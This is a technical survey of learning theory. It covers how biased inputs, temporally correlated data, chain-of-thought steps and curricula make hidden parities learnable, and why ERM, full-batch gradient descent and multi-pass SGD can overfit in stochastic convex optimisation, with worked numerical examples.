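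With 3,000 examples, the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.018, which is too large to rank the bits perfectly. But the five relevant bits are among the 20 with the highest correlations about 97% of the time. The learner can then test all 15,504 ways to choose five bits from those 20. Only the right choice fits every label, because any other parity of five bits agrees with the true one on at most 62.5% of these inputs. With about 10,000 examples, the five highest correlations identify the subset directly. Once the learner knows the subset, it can also compute the parity exactly on uniform inputs.

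A mean of 0.5 works only for small parities. With 25 relevant bits, the label's correlations with a relevant bit and with an irrelevant bit are both below 0.0000001. With a mean of 0.96 they are 0.375 and 0.346, a gap large enough to measure. Each bit is then −1 only 2% of the time, and 37% of inputs contain exactly one −1. The label of such an input is −1 if that bit is relevant and 1 if it isn't. If all the labels are correct, a learner can identify every relevant bit after about 600 examples on average, however many there are.

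### Training on one distribution, testing on another

*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of this effect. The training and test inputs come from different distributions, but the same rule labels both. Here the mismatch helps, mainly by saving computing time, although engineers usually regard it as a nuisance.

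Definitions of helpful training data differ in what the training distribution may depend on. The loosest definition lets it depend on the target, so the inputs can contain the answer. Medvedev and colleagues proved that SGD on a specially built network can learn any function with a small circuit from inputs that encode the circuit, and they describe this as a form of "cheating". Daniely and Malach's distribution also depends on the target, because the hidden bits all take the same value in half the examples.

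The stricter definition requires a single training distribution for the whole class, chosen without knowledge of the target. For parities on d bits, half of the training inputs are uniform and the other half have bits with mean 1 − 2/d. An efficient algorithm then learns every parity, for every test distribution, from on the order of

d² log(2d/ε) / (1 − 2η)²

examples, where η is the noise rate. The d² arises because the correlations of relevant and irrelevant bits differ by about 1/d, and measuring a difference that small takes about d² examples. For 50 bits, ε = 0.01 and clean labels, the formula gives 23,000 examples before constants. On uniform inputs with noisy labels, by contrast, the best known general method takes nearly exponential time.

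The corresponding theorem for SGD is much weaker. It covers a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with a penalty on the first layer's weights and a starting point that depends on how many bits matter. The number of examples it requires grows as d⁹, which for 50 bits exceeds the number of distinct inputs.

The experiment is better evidence about ordinary training. Medvedev and colleagues trained a standard two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, with up to 5% of the labels wrong. After a million steps with batches of 64, the network trained on the half-biased mixture predicted well on uniform inputs, while networks trained only on uniform or only on biased inputs did not. A biased input contains one −1 on average, so a network can fit such inputs without learning to handle the roughly 25 −1s in a typical uniform input. The correlation rule avoids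 this problem because it always outputs a parity.

The SGD result for arbitrary functions of k bits uses inputs in which each bit has its own random bias. A fixed bias can cancel the correlation between a relevant bit and the label, but a random one almost never does. A two-layer network trained on a mixture of these inputs and uniform ones needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the labels are noisy, the theorem guarantees only that the error is within a constant factor of the noise rate, and that constant depends on k.

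### Inputs that change one bit at a time

Sometimes the order of the data provides the missing information. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) studied a source whose first input is uniformly random. At each step, the source either repeats the previous input or flips one randomly chosen bit. Each input on its own is still uniform, but comparing successive examples can show which bits are relevant, because a parity's label changes only when a relevant bit flips. If five of 50 bits are relevant, it takes 114 flips on average for all five to flip at least once.

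To let gradient descent use this information, Cornacchia and colleagues train on a temporal-difference loss,

½(Δy − Δf)²,

where Δy is the change in the label between successive examples and Δf is the change in the network's output. The first-layer weights start at zero and every unit is active, so the first gradient for weight j is proportional to −Δy · Δxⱼ. For an irrelevant bit this product is always zero, because only one bit flips at a time and flipping an irrelevant one leaves the label alone. For a relevant bit in a parity, the product is +4 or −4 at each flip. These values average to zero in the long run, but their sum over a finite batch usually isn't zero. The relevant weights therefore move in random directions while the others stay where they are.

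One large step is enough to separate the two groups. The procedure then switches to squared loss and trains only the output weights. The total number of examples is proportional to d for fixed k, up to logarithmic factors, but grows exponentially with k. The theorem covers any function of k bits if flipping each relevant bit changes the output often enough.

Cornacchia and colleagues also proved a lower bound for SGD with large batches, clipped and noisy gradients, and any convex loss that scores one example at a time, such as squared loss. When a batch covers a very long stretch of the walk, the relation between neighbouring examples has little effect on the average gradient, which approaches its value for independent inputs. The bound is weak at realistic sizes. For a network of size proportional to d, it requires more than d steps only if the parity has at least seven bits and the batch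 contains more than d⁷ examples, or about 780 billion when d is 50.

Training with small batches gives different results. With one example per step, a four-layer network learned a parity of 5 out of 50 bits from the random walk using either the temporal-difference loss or squared loss, and squared loss was sometimes faster. The same network learned almost nothing from independent inputs. The proof uses the temporal-difference loss, but ordinary SGD may not need it. No theory yet explains why squared loss works here.

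### Showing the intermediate steps

Training data can also help by including intermediate steps as well as the final label. Language models often write out such steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a parity, the natural steps are the parities of parts of the hidden subset.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges these partial parities in a tree. With 32 hidden bits, the first level contains the parities of 16 pairs, the next level combines those results in pairs, and the fifth level gives the answer. A training sequence lists the 64 input bits followed by the 31 partial parities, the last of which is the label. Each partial parity is the product of two earlier entries, so even at the last step the learner chooses among only 4,371 pairs. A learner that sees only the label must choose among 1.8 × 10^18 subsets.

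The model is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with only one layer. To predict an entry, it takes a weighted average of the earlier entries and applies a fixed function that maps 0 to −1 and both 1 and −1 to 1. If the right two entries each get half the weight, the result is their product, so training only has to find those two entries.

The gradient reveals which two earlier entries multiply to give x_m, the entry to predict, because it contains averages of x_m · x_j · x_b, where x_j and x_b are earlier entries. For the right pair, this product is 1 in every example, while for other pairs its average over n examples is about 1/√n in size. Kim and Suzuki proved that one large gradient step on slightly more than d² examples is enough to learn any such parity.

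During this training, the model receives the true partial parities as inputs for the later steps. If it uses its own predictions instead, early mistakes corrupt all the later steps. Kim and Suzuki's alternative turns off each level until the previous one works, and it learns a k-bit parity in log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits.

They also proved that gradient descent on the final labels alone fails if the gradients contain small errors chosen by an adversary. With exponentially many examples, the proof rules out success in any polynomial number of steps. With d¹² examples, it rules out success only within about d^(1/4) steps, which is fewer than three for 64 bits.

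The gap is much clearer in experiments. On 100,000 64-bit examples with 32 relevant bits, a model trained on the labels alone made no progress, while a model that received the true intermediate steps solved the task within 350 passes through the data. When the model had to build on its own predictions without the silencing mechanism, its intermediate steps improved, but its final answers were still no better than guessing.

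The advantage extends beyond parities. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that with suitable intermediate steps even linear predictors can approximate any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. An algorithm that could efficiently learn all such functions from input–label pairs alone would break standard cryptography, but intermediate steps avoid this obstacle by showing the learner how the label is computed. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that if the same rule produces every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain.

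Real data rarely show every step. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers to compute the parity of d bits from mixed data. A fraction p of the examples listed every partial parity, starting with x₁, and the rest gave only the answer. The transformers learned to write correct long answers with probability p and otherwise guessed a single bit.

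Suppose the model has just written x₁. It could be the start of a long answer or a complete guess, and the probability that it starts a long answer is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2),

which exceeds ½ only if p is above 1/3. Below that fraction, a model that always picks the likeliest continuation stops after one bit and is right half the time. The experiments showed the same threshold. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, accuracy stayed near 50% even after about 10 million examples.

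Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards correct answers, then brought accuracy to 100% with very few more examples. Long answers are nearly always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so keeping only the correct answers doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises p from 0.25 to 0.4, which is above the threshold. In this idealised calculation, nine rounds are enough even if only one example in 1,000 shows the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a chain of linear models.

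A model that learns from intermediate steps may not have to keep writing them out. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies a simplified one-layer transformer that first learns a hidden parity from sequences containing all the steps. Training then removes the steps in stages, and the model learns to output the parity directly.

### Does the order of examples matter?

A curriculum presents examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) proves that training in two or more stages with differently biased inputs can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn a parity of k bits, compared with training on uniform inputs. For another class of functions, it proves that a bounded number of such stages does not help.

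Medvedev and colleagues argue that the mixture of inputs matters more than the order, because their networks learned from a shuffled mixture. But order can matter too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) analyses SGD with added gradient noise, trained first on sparse inputs and then on all the data. In some settings, this curriculum lets SGD learn a parity in fewer steps than it would need without it. There is no matching lower bound for SGD without added noise. The two findings are compatible if order matters mainly when easy examples are rare, so that their signal is lost in a shuffled batch. Half of the examples in Medvedev and colleagues' mixture are easy.

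*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tests a training order based on the worked solution. Given 16 input bits Xᵢ, the model writes 16 pairs of bits (Yᵢ, Zᵢ). It may choose each Yᵢ freely, but Zᵢ must be the parity of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁. A correct sequence earns a reward of 1, and one that only has the right format earns 0.1. A model that guesses every Zᵢ succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts, so reinforcement learning almost never has a success to learn from.

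Amani and colleagues' method, AdaBack, shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and asks it to finish. If the average reward on an example reaches 0.5, AdaBack reveals less of that solution next time, and otherwise more. When only the last pair is missing, guessing succeeds half the time. The model can also try both values of the last Y and find that the correct Z changes with it. They argue that this turns a parity of three bits into an easier parity of two.

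A Llama model with one billion parameters learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations with 1,024 worked solutions. Training on the full solutions followed by standard reinforcement learning never exceeded a reward of 0.1. R3, an earlier method that cuts solutions at fixed points and mixes all the pieces, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

The gains on real mathematics problems were smaller. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. GSM8k contains school-level word problems, and MATH and DeepScaleR contain harder ones.

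| Test and model size | Full solutions, then standard RL | AdaBack | Full solutions, then AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, 1 billion | 36.7 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| GSM8k, 3 billion | 72.7 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Two GSM8k problems joined, 3 billion | 42.7 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| MATH, 3 billion | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR, 3 billion | 9.1 | 10.6 | 12.5 |

On GSM8k, R3 scored slightly higher than AdaBack (41.5% against 39.2% for the smaller model). AdaBack also did not help when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred iterations.

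### What must the designer know?

If a designer has to know the answer to build helpful data, there seems to be little left to learn. How far this objection holds depends on the method:

| Training data | What the designer needs | Must the designer know the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased inputs, alone or as the first stage of a curriculum | The type of target, and labels for inputs of the designer's choice | No |
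| Random walk | Labels for successive inputs, kept in order | No |
| Inputs that encode the target | A description of the target | Yes |
| Intermediate steps | Correct steps for at least some examples | For a hidden parity, yes, because the steps give away the subset |
| Gradually revealed solutions | A worked solution for each training example, and a way to check answers | A way to solve the training examples, at least |

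The biased distribution is the same for all 2^50 parities on 50 bits, so only the labels contain information about which one is the target. The designer needs some way to label unusual inputs, such as an experiment or a human expert, and having one is an advantage over having only passively collected data. Given correct labels for 50 inputs, each with a single −1 in a different position, a learner could read off the subset of bits that defines the target.

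Medvedev and colleagues made this connection precise. If the training distribution may be drawn at random, a class is learnable in their sense exactly when a learner could learn it by choosing all its questions in advance, though the number of examples needed may differ slightly. For instance, a list of 1,000 questions can be turned into a training distribution by drawing from the list at random, and about 7,500 draws are typically enough to include every question.

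The equivalence allows the learner to be any efficient algorithm, so it does not guarantee that SGD on a network would succeed. Under cryptographic assumptions, some small circuits are hard to learn even for a learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, so no choice of inputs made independently of the target can make all small circuits easy to learn.

For intermediate steps, the objection is largely correct, because whoever writes out the partial parities already knows the subset, so training transfers a known procedure to a network. Even correct steps may not be enough if they come from more than one procedure. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two sources that always reach the same answer by different steps. Either source alone is easy to learn from. But if each covers a different part of the inputs and the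 boundary between the parts is hard to learn, then under cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn the target from the combined data, even when every training example is labeled with its source. A learner can still succeed if it is allowed to submit one answer per source and only the better one counts.

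## Does fitting the training data lead to good predictions?

The last few sections covered what makes the right weights easy to find. But a learner can find weights with the lowest possible training loss and still predict badly on new inputs. Theorists study this risk by itself using stochastic convex optimisation, a setting where minimising the training loss is easy.

A model here is a vector w of d weights with length at most 1. Its loss on an example z, written f(w, z), must be convex in w, meaning that the graph of the loss never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The loss must also be Lipschitz, which here means that moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss by at most r. One such loss is the absolute error |w · x − y| of a linear predictor whose inputs have length at most 1. The learner has n examples, and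 F(w) is the population loss.

### What one pass guarantees

One-pass SGD does well in this setting, and the proof is short. Let u be the model with the lowest population loss. The algorithm starts at w₁ = 0, and step t moves from w_t to w_t − ηg_t, where g_t is the gradient on a new example z_t and η is the step size. If this point lies outside the ball, the algorithm moves to the nearest point in the ball. After n steps it returns the average of w₁, …, w_n.

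Expanding the square shows how one step changes the squared distance to u. Since g_t has length at most 1,

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t · (w_t − u) + η².

When we add up this inequality over all n steps, every distance cancels except the first, which is at most 1, and the last, which cannot be negative. The average of g_t · (w_t − u) is therefore at most 1/(2ηn) + η/2. Three more observations turn this into a bound on the excess loss:

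1. A convex loss lies above its tangents, so f(w_t, z_t) − f(u, z_t) is at most g_t · (w_t − u).
2. The weights w_t depend only on the examples before z_t. For these weights z_t is a new example, so the expected value of f(w_t, z_t) is the population loss F(w_t).
3. By convexity again, the loss of the average model is at most the average of the losses.

The expected excess loss is therefore at most

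1/(2ηn) + η/2.

The best step size η is 1/√n, which makes the bound 1/√n as well. With 10,000 examples, η is 0.01 and the bound is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights d, so it is the same for ten weights as for ten billion. Nemirovski and Yudin proved in 1983 that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general by more than a constant factor.

### A model that fits the data and fails

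For yes-or-no functions, any learner that minimises the training loss needs about as few examples as the best learner, up to a logarithmic factor. This does not hold in stochastic convex optimisation. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives an example in which minimising the training loss (ERM) needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension d.

Take a large collection of vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most ½. In d dimensions there is room for at least 2^(d/6) of them. Each example is a random subset V of the collection, which contains each vector with probability ½, and the loss is

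f(w, V) = the larger of ½ and the largest v · w among the vectors v in V.

The model w = 0 has a loss of ½ on every example, which is the lowest possible. If w equals a vector v from the collection, the loss is 1 when V contains v and ½ when it doesn't. That model's population loss is therefore ¾, and its excess loss is ¼.

Now suppose that d = 600 and the learner has 100 examples. A given vector is missing from all 100 subsets with probability 2^(−100), and the collection contains 2^100 vectors, so at least one of them is missing from every subset with probability 63%. A model equal to this vector has a training loss of ½. It fits the data as well as any model can, and an ERM learner may return it. One-pass SGD guarantees an expected excess loss of at most 0.1 from the same 100 examples. (On this particular problem it does even better, because the loss is flat around zero and the weights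 never move.)

Each example in this construction takes about 2^(d/6) bits to describe, but the failure does not require such complicated losses. Feldman gave a version based on error-correcting codes in which an example takes about log d bits and a computer can evaluate the loss in time proportional to d.

Changing the probability with which V contains each vector shows how the failure depends on the accuracy. If this probability is 2ε instead of ½, a missing vector has an excess loss of only ε, but it takes about 1/ε times as many examples before every vector has appeared. ERM can therefore need on the order of d/ε examples. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are always enough, up to a logarithmic factor. In terms of n, the worst-case excess loss of ERM is about

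d/n + 1/√n.

Their proof compares the loss on each example with its tangent at the best model u. The loss never falls below this tangent. If u lies inside the ball, the average gap between them at any other model w equals the excess loss of w, because the average tangent is flat. Detecting a bad model is then like distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability 2ε from one with probability ε, which takes about 1/ε flips. Distinguishing ½ + ε from ½ − ε takes about 1/ε². The ball contains roughly (1/ε)^d models that differ noticeably from one another, and ruling out all the bad ones takes about d/ε examples. The tangents also vary from sample to sample, and the resulting error shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension.

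An older guarantee for ERM relies on uniform convergence, which means that the training loss is close to the population loss for every model at once. This takes about d/ε² examples. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, one-pass SGD needs 10,000 examples, ERM needs 110,000 and uniform convergence needs 10 million, up to constants and logarithms. When there are more weights than examples, as in most modern networks, neither the ERM result nor the uniform convergence result guarantees anything.

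### When every good fit is a bad model

Feldman's example also has a good minimiser, the zero vector, so a sensible rule for choosing among minimisers might avoid the bad ones. Perhaps most models that fit the data are good, an idea that researchers have tested on real networks. Feldman asked whether there is a problem, in a dimension proportional to n, where the only minimiser is bad. An earlier construction by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan had only one minimiser, which was bad, but its dimension grew exponentially with n, and some models with slightly higher training loss were good.

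Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a convex problem with 6n weights, where n is the number of training examples. With probability at least ½, every model whose training loss is within about n^(−1.5) of the minimum has an excess loss above a fixed constant. For n = 10,000, the model has 60,000 weights and the margin is on the order of one millionth.

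The construction splits the weights into a message part and a code part. Each example adds a linear term that shifts the message part, so near the minimum of the training loss the message part records which examples are in the training set. A second term links the two parts. Each possible list of examples gets a score equal to how well the message part matches the list, minus a small multiple of how far the code part points toward a vector that is bad for that list. The term is the largest of these scores, which makes it convex because each score is linear in the weights. The true list matches best and has the largest score, so the loss falls as the code part moves toward that list's bad vector, which no training example penalises. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

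In every convex problem, some model whose training loss is within about 1/√n of the minimum predicts well, where n is the number of training examples. For n = 10,000, that margin is 0.01. Nobody knows whether there are problems in which every model within a smaller margin, such as 0.001, predicts badly.

### Full-batch gradient descent

ERM is an abstract rule, and a bad minimiser matters only if a practical algorithm reaches it. Full-batch gradient descent starts at zero, which is the good minimiser in Feldman's example. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that it can still do as badly as the worst ERM. If the number of steps T is at most about d³, there is a problem on which the excess loss is on the order of

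min(d/n, 1) × min(η√T, 1).

With the standard step size of 1/√T and at most about n^1.5 steps, gradient descent has a worst-case error of d/n + 1/√n, the same as ERM.

Feldman's loss is flat around zero, so Livni added a term to push the weights away from there. A simplified version of this term is the largest of 0, −w₁, −w₂, …, −w_d. At zero this function has a kink where several slopes meet, and a gradient step may follow any of them. One slope makes the first weight grow, another the second, and so on. The first full-batch step uses the entire training set, so from then on the weights can carry a faint record of every example. Livni designed the loss so that this record determines the slope, and the weights that grow form a vector missing from all the training examples. Because the record determines the slope, the result doesn't depend on how a computer handles kinks.

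The constants in this theorem are tiny. Even when both factors equal 1, it guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.000007, for a loss whose slope can be as large as 4. One-pass SGD would need about 300 billion examples to guarantee a smaller excess loss on the same problem. The theorem shows that the error of gradient descent need not vanish as n grows with d, but not that the error is noticeable at ordinary sample sizes.

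### A second pass over the data

In the proof for one-pass SGD, the second observation requires that each example be new. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on every example, so the argument no longer works. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the guarantee itself also fails. From the end of the second pass onward, the worst-case excess loss is on the order of

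1/(ηT) + η√T,

where T counts the steps in all passes, up to n passes.

With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01 again, the excess loss after one pass is at most 0.01. After two passes T is 20,000, and the formula gives 1/200 + 0.01 × 141, or about 1.4. Two models in the ball can differ in loss by at most 2, so a bound this large allows an error that does not shrink as the number of examples grows. The step size that is best for one pass can therefore be harmful for two passes.

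The mechanism is similar to the one for full-batch gradient descent, but it takes effect later. During the first pass, the weights stay close to zero while tiny changes in them record the examples. By the second pass, the weights have recorded every example, and the gradients move them toward a vector that none of the examples penalises. This happens whether or not SGD reshuffles the data between passes. SGD that draws a random example at every step can fail in the same way after about n log n steps, by which time it has probably seen every example.

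How quickly the damage builds up within the second pass is unknown, and the proven damage is modest. For a loss function with slope up to 3 and a step size of 1/√n, the central lemma for two passes gives an excess loss of at least 0.0064. One pass guarantees an excess loss of at most 5/√n for such a function, which drops below 0.0064 only with more than about 600,000 examples. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a second pass does any harm with 10,000 examples.

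### Algorithmic stability

The usual way to analyse repeated passes over the data is to measure how much the trained model depends on any single example. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example with another and retraining changes the expected loss on every possible test example by at most ε. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability, and *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) applied it to SGD.

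Stability limits the gap between training loss and population loss. Let z be a training example and z′ a new example from the same distribution. If we retrain with z′ in place of z, the retrained model's loss on z′ is on average the same as the original model's loss on z, since each is a model's loss on one of its own training examples. By stability, the two models' losses on z′ differ by at most ε. The original model was not trained on z′, so its expected loss on z′ is the expected population loss. The expected training loss is therefore within ε of the expected population loss.

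For SGD, suppose that the loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes gradually as the weights move. Run SGD twice with the same random choices, on two training sets that differ in one example. Whenever both runs use the same example, a step that is not too large cannot move the two models further apart. Each step has a chance of only 1/n of picking the example that differs, and then the models move apart by at most 2η. After T steps their expected distance is at most

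2ηT/n.

With n = 10,000 training examples, step size η = 0.01 and two passes (T = 20,000 steps), the bound on the gap between test and training loss is 0.04. It falls to about 0.02 if SGD returns the average of its weights. The averaged model's training loss is at most 1/(2ηT) + η/2 = 0.0075 above the minimum, so its total excess loss is below 0.03. For smooth losses, a second pass therefore does little harm.

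A kink breaks this argument. Take the loss |w| with a single weight, and let the two runs have weights 0.001 and −0.001. The slopes at these points are 1 and −1, so a step of size 0.01 takes the weights to −0.009 and 0.009. Both runs used the same loss, and the distance between them grew from 0.002 to 0.018. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, proved that without smoothness the distance can reach the order of

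η√T + ηT/n

and never exceeds four times this value. At the standard step size of 1/√n, η√T is already 1 after a single pass, which makes the bound useless, since two models in the ball are never more than 2 apart. Bassily and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so gradient descent can really be this unstable.

One-pass SGD nevertheless predicts well at this step size, and stability cannot explain why. Vansover-Hager and colleagues constructed a problem in which one-pass SGD does well on new examples and badly on its own training examples. Each example is again a random subset of a large collection of vectors, but each vector is now included with probability only 1/(4n²). The collection is so large that, with probability at least ½, some vector appears in all of the first n/16 examples and in none of the later ones. The weights stay near zero during those first examples and then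 move toward this vector. The final model has a high loss on a sixteenth of its training set, but almost none of the new examples contain the vector, so the population loss is much lower than the training loss. The guarantee for one-pass SGD comes only from each example being new when SGD uses it.

### Restoring the guarantee

Two remedies make repeated use of the data safe on every convex problem. The first is to penalise large weights by minimising

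training loss + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty adds curvature to the objective, so replacing one example moves the minimiser only slightly, and the gap between training and population loss is on the order of 1/(λn). The penalty also raises the loss of the solution by at most λ/2. With λ = 1/√n, both effects are on the order of 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. The training loss of this solution can be 0.005 above the minimum, while the margin within which every model can fail is only about a millionth. Feldman showed that ERM can still fail with a different penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, although that penalty helped in Ng's experiments on feature selection.

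The second remedy is to take much smaller steps. For a given number of steps T, the sum 1/(ηT) + η√T is smallest at η = T^(−3/4), where it equals 2T^(−1/4). To bring this down to the order of 1/√n, the algorithm needs on the order of n² steps. For 10,000 examples and SGD, the formula gives these values, without constants:

| Passes | Step size | Worst-case excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
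| 2 | 0.01 | constant |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

Even with the best step size, the worst-case error of SGD is many times higher after two passes than after one, and it takes about 10,000 passes, or 100 million steps, to return to the same order. Full-batch gradient descent also needs 100 million steps, each computing a gradient on all 10,000 examples, for a total of a trillion gradients compared with 10,000 for one-pass SGD. Livni proved that this many steps are both necessary and sufficient when there are more weights than examples.

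Very long training brings back the other term in the bound of Bassily and colleagues, ηT/n. Suppose the steps are so small that η√T is negligible. Until recently, the only proof that gradient descent can then overfit required a number of steps exponential in n. Burla and Livni proved that the excess loss can be on the order of √(ηT/n^1.5) once ηT is larger than √n. The upper and lower bounds still differ, as these values for 10,000 examples show:

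| ηT | Excess loss is at most about | Excess loss can be at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | constant | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | constant | constant |

When ηT is between n and n^1.5, gradient descent may therefore be unstable but still predict fairly well. Researchers don't yet know which of the two bounds is closer to the truth.

### Smooth losses

The lower bounds for gradient descent and multi-pass SGD all rely on kinks in the loss. Many common losses, such as the squared and logistic losses, have no kinks, so the term η√T disappears from their stability bound. Any number of passes is then safe if the total movement ηT stays around √n.

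The guarantees are even better when some model has a low population loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) analyses momentum, a common variant in which each step also continues part of the previous one. It gives a bound on the excess loss of order √(L/n), where L is the population loss of the best model. If L = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. The bound holds for any number of passes, but the step size has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so 100 times as many passes require steps 100 times smaller.

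Averaging the weights is also less important for smooth losses. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) that, with a well-chosen step size, the final weights of SGD after T steps have an excess loss of about 1/T + σ/√T, up to logarithmic factors. σ measures how much the gradients on single examples vary at the best model. If the best model has a zero gradient on every example, σ is 0, and 10,000 steps give an excess loss on the order of 0.0001.

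Plain ERM can fail even when the loss is smooth. Feldman replaced the kinks in the construction with smooth curves and found that a model that minimises the training loss can still have an excess loss of 1/128 when n is at most d/6. Smoothness helps an algorithm that limits how far its weights move, but it does not ensure that every minimiser predicts well. It is also unknown how gradient descent performs on smooth losses once ηT exceeds n, where the stability bound gives no guarantee.

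For neural networks the loss isn't convex, and two runs whose training sets differ in one example can drift apart even on steps where they use the same example. Hardt and colleagues obtained a stability bound for smooth losses by shrinking the step size as c/t at step t. On average, SGD first uses the differing example about halfway through the first pass, when the steps are already small. With suitable constants, the bound after T steps on n examples grows only as √T/n. But such steps barely move the weights late in training. The step sizes from step 10,001 to step 20,000 add up to 0.69c, less than the size of the first step.

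### From worst cases to typical problems

All the failures above occur on problems that theorists built to make an algorithm fail. Burla and Livni note that their theorem proves only that there is a convex problem on which all near-minimisers fail, and that this won't happen on every convex problem. They study the worst case because one-pass SGD, regularised ERM and gradient descent with small steps succeed on every convex problem. The success of these algorithms therefore can't depend on a property shared by all models with low training loss.

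Another objection is that stochastic convex optimisation has no notion of a prediction, since each example assigns losses directly to the weights. In *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction*, Schliserman and Koren (2024) studied linear predictors, which do make predictions. If the predictor has a single output w · x, ERM and full-batch gradient descent both learn from about 1/ε² examples in any dimension. The loss on each example then depends on the weights only through that one number, and uniform convergence holds however many weights there are, which rules out constructions like Feldman's. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether a second pass of SGD can do similar damage in the single-output case.

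With k outputs, such as one score for each of k categories, ERM can need about k/ε² examples. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 100 examples for one output and 100,000 for 1,000 outputs. Schliserman and Koren also showed that any stochastic convex optimisation problem with d weights can be rewritten as a linear prediction problem with about d outputs, so the bad cases also occur in linear prediction if there are enough outputs. Their lower bound for ERM restricts the weights to a ball around a specially chosen matrix. Magen and Shamir proved in 2023 that if the ball is centred on zero instead, the number of examples needed does not grow with k.

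On some ordinary problems, repeated passes are better than one. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) examines linear regression with d inputs and noisy labels. The difficulty depends on the condition number κ, which compares how much the inputs vary in their most and least variable directions. The step size must be small enough for the most variable direction, so a single pass makes little progress along the least variable one. For large n, the excess loss of one-pass SGD is at least on the order of σ²dκ/n under any step-size schedule, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With enough passes and a suitable schedule, it falls to about σ²d/(2n), the best possible, so one pass is worse by a factor at least on the order of κ. Reusing data also helps on some non-convex problems, as it did for networks that search for a few hidden directions.

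## What do these results explain about how real models generalise?

A model generalises if it predicts about as well on new inputs as on its training examples. Gradient descent can fail at this even on convex problems, yet image classifiers usually generalise well, although many have far more weights than training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that such networks can also fit random labels, so the size of the set of functions they can represent cannot explain why they generalise.

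### Networks that fit random labels

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks again with the same step sizes after replacing every label with a random category. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

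| Network | Weights | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the networks trained on random labels had memorised the training set and learned nothing else. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

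This result makes two kinds of guarantee useless for such networks. A bound based on VC dimension limits the gap between training and test error for every function in the class and every data source, including one with random labels, where the gap is 90 percentage points. Any correct bound of this kind for this network and 50,000 examples must therefore allow a gap of 90 points, even when the labels are true. Uniform stability has the same weakness because it also limits the gap for every data source. A training procedure that produces a gap of 90 points on random labels can be ε-uniformly stable only if ε is at least about 0.9.

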